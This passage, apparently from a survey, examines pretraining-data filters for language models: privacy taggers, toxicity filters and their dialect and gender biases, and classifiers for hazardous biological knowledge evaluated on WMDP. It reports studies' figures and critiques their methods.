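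The 66.6% failure rate and the 98% recall in the model card could both be right, because small error rates add up over many names. A tagger that missed 2.2% of mentions independently would miss at least one in about 67% of reports with 50 mentions. Real misses cluster, so the true miss rate per mention may be higher. The definitions also differ. Privacy Filter looks for private people, while Walia and colleagues counted any person's name, perhaps including police officers' names. Still, the document-level figure is closer to what matters for privacy, because one missed mention is enough to identify someone.

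Presidio's result looks even stranger beside *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), where it caught all 900 personal details in 100 synthetic CVs. That test was much easier than the score suggests, because the software already had the name of each CV's owner and pattern rules could find the phone numbers and addresses. The only names it had to find were those of the referees, which the researchers drew from a list of five. Pattern rules alone missed all the referees' names. The recogniser also tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person until the researchers added a list of words to ignore.

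Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, compared taggers on 1,283 human-labelled passages in seven languages. Graehl's own tagger had an F1 of 88.2 out of 100, compared with 69.1 for the open tagger GLiNER2, 61.4 for Presidio, and 37.0 for the best of five versions of Privacy Filter. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped at least 80% with the labelled text, even if it had the wrong type, since a redactor removes the text either way.

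Graehl chose each tagger's cut-off with unusual care, using separate development texts and taking the middle of the range of settings that did about equally well instead of the single best, which might have won by luck. But part of the lead probably comes from learning how people had labelled such text. Adding human-labelled corpora to the training data raised F1 by about ten points on the human-labelled tests and made almost no difference on text that language models had labelled. Human annotators also disagree with each other. Graehl notes that agreement among several people who labelled a set of court cases was 82.6%, by a stricter measure that also required the same boundaries and type.

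### How far to trust a tagger's score

*On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) measured calibration for three small recognisers from the GLiNER family. Their expected calibration error was between 0.24 and 0.47, well above most of the figures for moderation classifiers, and the scores were too high in every group. The scores were still useful for ranking, since a correct tag had a 76–86% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one. Temperature scaling cut the error by roughly half. On one set of news text, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.28, which is still too high to treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the tag is correct.

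The cause is at least partly the one Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers. *Boundary Smoothing for Named Entity Recognition* (2022) trained an entity recogniser on a standard news dataset. After about ten passes through the data, the loss on unseen text began to rise although F1 was still improving. The paper proposes giving some of the credit for a correct answer to spans that start or end one word away from the labelled name. With this change, the loss kept falling throughout training.

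Direct measurements of calibration are hard to find for entity linkers. *Fast End-to-End Wikification* tests whether a confidence score can pick out a linker's likely errors, so that a slower tool can redo them, but that test depends only on how the scores rank the links. *Entities of Interest* (2021) points out that the scale of the scores depends on the model behind the linker, and that users can normalise them over the candidates for each name. Normalised scores look like probabilities, but they leave out the possibility that no candidate is right. Suppose the government vet in the anthrax article has no Wikidata entry but shares a name with a footballer and a senator. If the footballer's raw score were 0.02 and the senator's 0.01, normalising would turn them into 0.67 and 0.33, and the footballer would pass a cut-off of 0.6.

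A high cut-off can leave systematic errors in place. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) ran a ready-made entity recogniser on 16.3 billion tokens of text from American newspapers published between 1795 and 1930, and discarded every tag that scored below 0.85. Among the remaining tags, the second most common organisation after Congress was "WM", with 455,265 mentions, which is probably the old abbreviation for William. Cargnelutti and colleagues call the tags experimental and warn users not to take them at face value, because the names may differ from those in the recogniser's training data and the scanned text contains errors.

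Even a perfectly calibrated recogniser can miss half the names in a corpus, because calibration is measured only on the names it tags. Recalibration can't recover the missed names because they have no scores to adjust.

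## Toxicity filters and whose text they remove

Toxicity filters classify text largely by its vocabulary. Some words and spellings are common both in abuse and in the ordinary writing of particular groups, so a filter can remove far more harmless text by or about those groups than by or about other people.

### Three designs

The simplest toxicity filter is a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the word list behind C4 began as a way to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A wrongly listed word did little harm there, but the C4 developers deleted every document that contained a listed word. The list includes "sex", so the filter removes sex education along with pornography. Another common list, Hatebase, focuses on racist and misogynist slurs.

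The second design is a fast classifier built on word fragments. *Dolma* trained two fastText classifiers on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a set of forum comments that people had tagged as toxic, threatening, insulting, obscene or hateful towards an identity group. One learned to recognise obscene comments, and the other learned to recognise comments with any of the other tags. The filter removes single sentences, so it might remove the farmer's oath from the anthrax article and keep everything else. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 makes little difference. At 0.0004, the filter removed 29–35% of the data, about five times as much as at the chosen cut-off of 0.4.

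Neural classifiers, the third design, read each word in its context. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building training corpora, trained a small transformer called DeBERTaV3 on 320,000 Jigsaw comments to reproduce the scores of Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service. It tested the classifier by measuring how well its scores correlated with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. This test can't reveal mistakes that the classifier shares with Perspective.

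Filters are only part of what developers do about harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted the methods in their 55 technical reports into eight strategies:

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections | BERT |
| Document seeding | Pick pages by a rule, such as links with enough votes on Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based | Keep pages that resemble a trusted collection | Gopher |
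| Toxicity classifier | Remove text with a high toxicity score | Dolma |
| Rule-based | Remove text that contains listed words or breaks other rules | C4 |
| Address blacklists | Remove whole websites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Have people choose the sources or label the data | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Filter by the developer's own policy | Gemini |

For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of any strategy. They name only Dolma's developer as having checked a toxicity filter for bias against dialects. That check compared Reddit forums for different countries, and the share of comments flagged as toxic always differed by less than five percentage points. The comparison assumes that people in every country are equally toxic, and it can't detect bias against a dialect that only some people in a country use.

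### How labels turn into false positives

A classifier learns which words go with the label "toxic" in its training data, whatever the reason. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied this in comments from pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. People often use words such as "gay" in insults there, so a classifier trained on the comments treats them as signs of abuse. Slides from Data Council, a conference organiser, give a toxicity score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today."

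Suppose 500 training comments contain "gay" and 300 of them are abusive. A new comment that contains the word but is otherwise neutral will score about 0.6. The odds correction for a lower base rate would reduce every score, but the neutral comment would still rank above many real insults. If the developers add 1,000 harmless texts containing the word, only 300 of 1,500 are abusive, and the score falls to about 0.2. This remedy works only for words that somebody thought to check. In the version described in the slides, developers added 4,620 harmless examples from Wikipedia articles to 127,820 comments.

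Dialect is harder to balance because it shows in grammar and spelling as well as in words, and because the labels may be wrong. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets labeled tweets in the dialect offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so at least some of the original labels probably came from misreading.

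Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found the same bias in all of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study in which annotators who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would make both kinds of error.

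Real tweets in different dialects may also differ in content, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) avoids this problem by rewriting the same image-generator prompts in several dialects. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell to about 8% for Jamaican English. Another filter, OMod, caught less harmful content when it was in dialect. Dialect can therefore raise or lower a filter's scores, so a developer would have to test each filter on each dialect. These error rates may differ for web pages, which are much longer than prompts.

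A toxicity classifier can also be miscalibrated for a whole language. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that at a typical cut-off, Perspective would remove more than four times as many German tweets as English ones. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones, so the gap is unlikely to be due to German tweets being ruder. Removing a fixed share of the text in each language, as the *Apertus* developers did, avoids this problem.

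### Text written in African American English

Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without its blocklist to measure what the blocklist removed. They used a classifier trained on 60 million tweets to label each document's variety of English. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

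These percentages depend on the dialect labels, which Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later checked in *Data Caricatures*. Three native speakers of African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect, read texts that the same classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those that scored 0.9 or more. This miscalibration is unusual because the classifier's most confident labels are the least reliable. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and artists' names.

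Many rap lyrics contain listed words, but lyrics explain little of the high removal rate. Nearly 15% of the documents labelled as African American Language shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics before the blocklist was applied, and 12% did afterwards. Combined with Deas and colleagues' document counts, these figures imply that the list removed about half of the labelled documents with lyrics and about 35% of the other labelled documents, compared with about 7.6% of C4 as a whole. The matching method does miss some lyrics.

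The blocklist also changed the mix of dialect features in the remaining text. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. A model trained on C4 would learn from less text in the dialect, and from an unrepresentative sample of it.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web texts, using 235,490 documents labelled as African American Language and the same number labelled as White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language texts scores that made them less likely to be kept. This is weaker evidence about toxicity filtering than about quality filtering, because only one of the 16 is a toxicity filter, the Dolma classifier, which was among the thirteen. Four of the 16 are ratings of different qualities by a single system, so they aren't independent tests.

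The experiment also compared average scores, which don't show how much text a filter would remove. Deas and colleagues put all the filters on one scale by converting scores to standard deviations from each filter's mean. If scores followed a bell curve and the two groups were 0.2 standard deviations apart, a cut-off that removed 5% of the higher-scoring group would remove 7.4% of the lower-scoring group. This conversion wouldn't work for Dolma's toxicity scores, which cluster near 0 and 1. The texts came from the dialect classifier's most confident range, scores of at least 0.8, where the native speakers had found its labels least reliable in C4.

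In a second test, the researchers used samples known to come from transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven filters were more likely to keep the conversations than either of the other two, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The filters thus keep everyday speech comparatively often, but the web contains few transcripts of it. Choosing other sources might therefore improve the dialect's representation more than adjusting the filters would. In the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, the dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.0009% in one filtered for educational value to 0.18% in one with little filtering.

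### Text that mentions women and men

A filter can also remove text because of the people it mentions, regardless of who wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on web text in which they had identified the gender and origin of the people mentioned. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
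|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| FastText trained on Jigsaw | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.8 | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

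The two small classifiers, fastText and profanity-check, removed mentions of Western women three to four times as often as mentions of Western men. Perspective removed about 29 mentions of Western women per sample, compared with the 24 it would have removed at the men's rate, a gap too small to mean much. The quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women, and they removed so much text that they changed the corpus far more than any toxicity filter did.

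The filters also differed in which sentences they flagged as toxic. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that fastText flagged. Perspective flagged far fewer sentences than either, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of those. The choice of filter therefore partly determines what counts as harmful.

The words that triggered the blocklists suggest that some of the removals were mistakes. The most common match from C4's list was "dick", and since every sentence in the test mentioned a person, some of these matches were probably men called Dick. The second most common match from Hatebase's list was "married to".

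### The 2026 audit

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared four corpus filters with three of the guard models that check chatbots. They took sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl documents and found mentions of gender and region by matching words and linking names to Wikidata. The filters were C4's blocklist, Hatebase, Dolma's fastText classifier and HateBERT, a neural classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guard models were Llama-Guard from Meta, MD-Judge from an academic project and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba.

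The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, while Llama-Guard had a kappa of 0.30–0.34 with each of them. C4's blocklist had a kappa of 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama-Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model.

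Stranisci and colleagues conclude that guard models' decisions depend on the words on blocklists. The guard models and the blocklist may also agree simply because both are meant to catch sexual content. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can't show whether a guard model is responding to the word "sex" or to the meaning of the sentence.

The audit then compared how often each system flagged mentions of different groups. The table below omits HateBERT because it flagged under 0.5% of the mentions of each group listed.

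| Mentions of | C4's blocklist | Hatebase | Dolma | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
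| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

C4's blocklist and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The differences between Central America and Western Europe were larger still, but Dolma and Hatebase flagged mentions of Central America less often. When three systems flag almost every sentence about a region, many of those sentences may be near-copies from a few sites. The audit's confidence intervals treat each sentence as independent, so they would overstate the strength of evidence from such a cluster.

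Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary sentence about a group. They can also differ between groups that a filter treats the same. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention group A and 1,000 mention group B, and a blocklist flags 20 in each. Other filters flag another 20 about A but only 5 about B. Among the flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is 50% for A (20 of 40) and 80% for B (20 of 25), although it flags 2% of all the sentences about each group.

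The selection affects the guard models' results too. If more of the transgender mentions entered the set because of sexual words, those sentences will contain more sexual content, which guard models also flag. The published rates also don't entirely fit the description of the set. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%.

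The 2025 experiment supports the direction of the result for women, because it started from sentences that no filter had selected. In that experiment, C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The evidence is weaker for transgender people and Central America, because the experiment has no matching figures for them.

### What the annotators would have kept

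Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about scraping skin to examine a wart, but one student wanted to keep it as health information.

The 88.5% figure can't be read as the share of a filter's removals that are mistakes, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are harder to judge than typical flagged text. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 sentences, of which 800 are plainly abusive and 200 are disputed. A sample made up mostly of the disputed ones would make the filter look much worse than it is.

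The two students also agreed only moderately. They gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, but their kappa was 0.46, because two people who keep most sentences will often agree by chance. If both removed about the same share, each removed about one sentence in six, and they agreed on removing about 9% of the sample. Depending on how the researchers combined their answers, the students may therefore have kept around 90% of the whole sample, about the same share as of the flagged sentences. The 90% figure would then mainly reflect how seldom these two students wanted to remove anything.

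Some of their decisions were hard. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as goods, including an advertisement for webcam performers. They marked 22 for keeping, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, because removal would make sex workers less visible. The most common reasons for keeping text were practical information (76 sentences) and political viewpoints (54).

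### Hateful text that passes every filter

The audit also looked at 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Llama-Guard flagged some of these, most often for intellectual property and privacy, which toxicity filters aren't designed to detect. But MD-Judge classed 2,948 of the 257,210 as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people, content that three of the filters are meant to catch.

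Those 2,948 sentences are about 1.1% of the unflagged set, and no person checked them all. If MD-Judge wrongly flags even 1% of harmless sentences, most of the 2,948 are harmless. The count also leaves out hateful sentences that MD-Judge missed too, so the true number of hateful sentences in the unflagged set could be higher or lower.

Blocklists miss abuse that uses no listed word. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to the list's lack of words aimed at transgender people. Writers can also disguise listed words with asterisks or altered spellings, as Deas and colleagues found in many of the African American Language texts that remained in C4 after filtering. Their annotators judged 29% of the remaining texts inappropriate for a model to generate.

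*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compared two ways of finding toxic text in C4. A word list flagged 0.01% of documents and a classifier flagged 5.75%. The word list's low figure is unsurprising, because C4 had already been filtered with a similar list. The classifier's figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted a whole document as toxic if the classifier flagged a single sentence.

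A stricter cut-off catches more toxic text but soon removes much more harmless text too. *DataComp* (2023), a large collection of images with captions, used the neural classifier Detoxify to remove captions that scored above 0.1 in any category. Some sexual captions still got through, but lowering the cut-off further sharply increased the false positives.

Quality filters do not make up for these gaps. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, the filter based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the blocklists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, so the share of toxic text in the corpus rose by about a quarter. The filter based on Wikipedia also kept toxic sentences more often than others.

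### Intended removal and disputed harm

A filter can remove mentions of some groups more often than others and still work as intended. In the 2025 experiment, the most common occupation among Western women in removed sentences was pornographic actor, although it wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. A developer who wants to exclude pornography will remove more mentions of women if pornographic pages mention more women. Deas and colleagues found that C4's blocklist removed many inappropriate and stereotyped texts, as its users intended.

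C4's blocklist removed a lot of text that wasn't sexual. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed documents by vocabulary, and only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage.

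To separate bias from intended removal, an audit would have to report what share of the harmless documents about each group the filter removes. None of these corpus audits does so. Such an audit would also need annotators to agree on what is harmless, and they often don't. Deas and colleagues' three annotators agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text (kappa 0.62). They agreed much less on whether a text was appropriate for a model to generate (0.19), and no better than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes (−0.02). The share of texts judged inappropriate, 29%, is therefore a rough figure.

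### Rewriting instead of deleting

Arnett and colleagues keep flagged text in a changed form, so a false positive does less harm. They work with old, out-of-copyright books and newspapers, where text is scarce and blocklists make unusual mistakes. In one newspaper collection, for example, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or other animal.

Celadon is a small neural classifier trained to imitate toxicity scores from Llama 3.1. Llama scored two million passages in nine languages for five kinds of harm: violence, and discrimination by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. Each score runs from 0, for a neutral mention, to 3, for open incitement. Celadon labels 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, whereas Llama takes almost three and a half hours.

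Passages whose five scores add up to 3 or less stay as they are, unless all 3 points come from one category. Llama writes a content warning for those exceptions and for passages that total 4 to 6, explaining why the text may be harmful. It rewrites passages that total 7 or more to remove the toxicity while keeping as much of the style and wording as it can. If a flagged passage appears harmless, Llama can note this in the warning or, at the rewriting step, return the text unchanged.

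Because the rule adds up the scores, it is lenient towards hatred of a single kind. A passage must score in at least three categories to reach 7. An open call for violence against a racial group could score 3 for race and 3 for violence and would stay in the corpus word for word with a warning.

The tests of Celadon share the weaknesses of other tests that rely on a model's labels. Arnett and colleagues chose Llama and its instructions using only 15 human-scored passages, then had Llama label both the training passages and the 133,000 test passages. Celadon's accuracy on ability-based discrimination was 98.5%, but about 98% of the training passages scored 0 in that category, so always answering 0 would do nearly as well. When the researchers weighted the four scores to allow for this imbalance, accuracy was 70% to 75% in every category.

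Rewriting has a drawback for historical text, because it replaces the words of the period with a modern model's. It also requires running a large language model on every flagged passage, which is affordable when only a few passages have high scores but would be expensive if the classifier flagged 5% of the web.

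## Classifiers for hazardous knowledge

Judging whether a virology paper would help someone build a weapon takes far more expertise than recognising a slur, so developers of hazardous-content classifiers get their labels from a small number of experts or from language models. The two most detailed public studies, one led by the non-profit EleutherAI and the other by Anthropic, both rely on WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge, which affects what their classifiers detect.

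### From expert-selected papers to a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues started with WMDP's biology papers, which experts had sorted into risky and general. They gave 15,231 of the risky papers to a large Llama model and asked it for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then had the model check whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in risky papers, so up to 60% could still be in general ones. This left 6,178 terms.

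A random sample of 100 terms from the list includes "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly", "inactivated vaccine" and the name of a common DNA extraction kit. Documents containing at least two of the list's terms go to the classifier, and the rest stay in the corpus. The rule doesn't adjust for document length, so it escalates long documents more often than short ones. If 1% of the corpus were hazardous, the list used alone would have a precision of about 12%.

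The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small transformer that reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents from three sources:

| Source | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with labels from the WMDP collection | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| A Llama model's rewrites of such texts | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages that Llama labelled | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

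About 90% of the hazardous examples are scientific papers or rewrites of them. The web pages are more like the corpus, but their labels are skewed towards "hazardous". The researchers told Llama to label borderline text as hazardous, and to favor that label for technical text about COVID.

### Why 0.0105 is not a 1% chance

The filter removes a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105. O'Brien and colleagues chose this cut-off because it removed about 5% of the documents in the final training stage, so it reflects how much text they were willing to lose. If 0.0105 were a true probability, the cut-off would be the best choice only if keeping a hazardous document were 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one, which the researchers don't claim.

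The true chance that a text scoring 0.0105 is hazardous is hard to work out, because different faults skew the score in opposite directions. The classifier's training set was 34% hazardous, but Llama labelled only 11.4% of keyword-flagged web pages hazardous. Correcting the odds for that difference lowers the chance to about 0.3%. However, neural classifiers tend to be overconfident. If correcting this one took a temperature of 2, a score of 0.0105 would mean a chance of about 9%.

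The odds correction may be wrong for web pages. Only 10.9% of the web pages in the training set were hazardous, and a classifier can easily tell a web page from a scientific paper, so it may have learned a different base rate for each. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cut-off of 0.5, and the result fits this explanation. It removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, all of them web pages. That is 11.2% of the pages that the keyword list had flagged, almost the same share that Llama labelled hazardous. At 0.5, the classifier therefore flags about as many web pages as Llama would, though not necessarily the same ones.

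The choice of cut-off affects many documents in the final training stage, which has more scientific text. The keyword list flagged 9.36% of the documents in this stage. The classifier scored 22% of the flagged documents above 0.5 and another 31%, about 2.6 million documents, between 0.0105 and 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released a model with the 0.5 cut-off, but the paper gives no test results for it, so readers can't tell whether removing those 2.6 million documents reduced the model's hazardous knowledge.

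### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used two main filters:

- The strong filter used the keyword list alone throughout, removing 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the final-stage documents.
- The weak filter also used the list alone for pretraining, but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

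The two models differ only in the last eleventh of their training, so both results mostly measure the effect of the keyword list. The table shows the models' scores on WMDP's 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions. Random guessing would score 25% in every row.

| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that other models could answer without seeing the question | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
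| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 asked without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

On the full test, the unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above chance. The strong filter removed 46% of that margin and the weak filter 42%.

The full test is a poor measure of knowledge, however, because many questions can be answered from the wording of the choices alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which is higher than either filtered model's score. O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the answer choices without the questions, and the models still got 50–55% right. All three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 if each had guessed at random.

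Those 405 questions do test some biology, because a model can sometimes pick out the only true statement among four without seeing the question. This may be why filtering lowered the scores on them too. On the other 868 questions, the filtered models still scored nine or ten points above chance, which could reflect remaining knowledge or subtler shortcuts.

In the version without options, the researchers separately measure how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, and take the most probable as its choice. Both filtered models scored so close to 25% that the difference could be due to chance. By this measure, filtering removed nearly all the knowledge that the test can detect.

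The best test of the classifier is another model, whose data the researchers filtered with both the list and the classifier in both stages. It scored 35.3% on the 868 questions and 25.7% without answer options, about the same as the strong-filter model. The classifier therefore let the researchers keep some documents that the list had flagged, with no measurable loss of safety.

Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. Average accuracy on four general tests was 56.1% with no filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. On one of these tests, MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, the scores were 44.9%, 43.2% and 44.8%, in the same order.

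The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. Much of this gain may be noise, because the unfiltered model scored 51.9% in another experiment in the same paper. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science similar. A developer who deleted the documents without replacing them might see a larger drop in performance.

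Filtering could also have lowered the hazardous-biology scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of WMDP's risky papers. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. They did much better when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer, nearly matching the unfiltered model, according to a summary by O'Brien and colleagues.

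### A better test score and a worse filter

Chen and colleagues compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Method | How it judges a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless text |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules |
| Fine-tuned holdout loss | Checks whether a model trained on harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does |
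| Prompted holdout loss | Makes the same comparison, but the first model sees harmful documents in its prompt instead of training on them |
| FastText | Averages learned numbers for words and word pairs |
| Named entities | Measures how densely the document mentions items on a list of hazardous names |

The prompted classifier had the best F1 on the synthetic test documents, at 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet over a pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They tried it alone, with the list of names, and with Sonnet as a second step. They compared the filters by training pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

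Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Adding Sonnet made the filter worse, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that written rules may capture the category less well than labelled examples do.

An invented example shows how this could happen, assuming that Sonnet was used to confirm or clear the documents that the small classifier had flagged. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents and the small classifier flags 900 of them. If they resembled test documents that directly answer a question about weapons, Sonnet might confirm 96%, and the filter would remove 864. But if they were real journal articles and lecture notes, Sonnet might confirm only 30% because few of them mention weapons, and the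 filter would remove 270 and leave 730.

Missed documents can't explain why the score rose above that of the unfiltered model. The rise could be noise, or an effect of the extra documents Chen and colleagues used to keep the two datasets the same size.

They chose the small classifier alone, with a cut-off of 0.939, and report that it reduced performance on hazardous questions by 33% relative to the random baseline. The model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing among four answers would give 25%:

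(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Without subtracting the baseline, the relative drop is about 9%. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have known about 12% of the answers before filtering and 8% after.

Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each accuracy. If these are standard errors, the reduction could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. The true effect may also be smaller than 33%, because the researchers seem to have chosen the cut-off after seeing results for several cut-offs.

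O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed a larger share of the above-chance score than Chen and colleagues' filter did, but their unfiltered model also started much further above chance. Chen and colleagues' model scored so low before filtering that always choosing the longest answer would probably have beaten it. Chen and colleagues' result may not hold for a larger model, which could have learned more from the documents that the filter missed.

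### A category learned from one literature

Both studies measured success with WMDP questions, and both used WMDP to build or test their classifiers. Chen and colleagues had a model answer WMDP questions to produce their harmful test documents. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used as examples of risky text include the sources of WMDP's questions. A filter that removes text resembling those papers should do well on this measure, whether or not it removes what a weapon-builder would need. WMDP's questions also cover knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

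The category that the biology classifier learned is therefore closer to "resembles these papers" than to "would help someone build a weapon". O'Brien and colleagues published random samples of the documents that the weak filter removed, and many look harmless:

- a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease
- a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID
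- a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave
- a programmer's question about how to make software harder to reverse-engineer

The review at least resembles the papers in subject and style. The tournament and oil-price articles have little in common with them beyond the pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues don't explain why the filter removed the programming question, but they think their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

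Hazardous text can also look ordinary. A laboratory technician might write a forum post, in everyday words, about why a procedure kept failing and what finally worked. This could be more useful to someone with little training than a journal article, but it might contain none of the 6,178 terms. The classifier would then never score it, so neither a better classifier nor a lower cut-off would help. The anthrax article from the local newspaper could look hazardous because it uses some of the right vocabulary, but it would teach nobody to make a weapon.

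Scoring documents one at a time also misses information that is dangerous only in combination. Ten pages could each be harmless but together describe most of a dangerous process. Document-level filtering can also remove a whole textbook because of one hazardous paragraph, although *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* avoids this by removing individual tokens.

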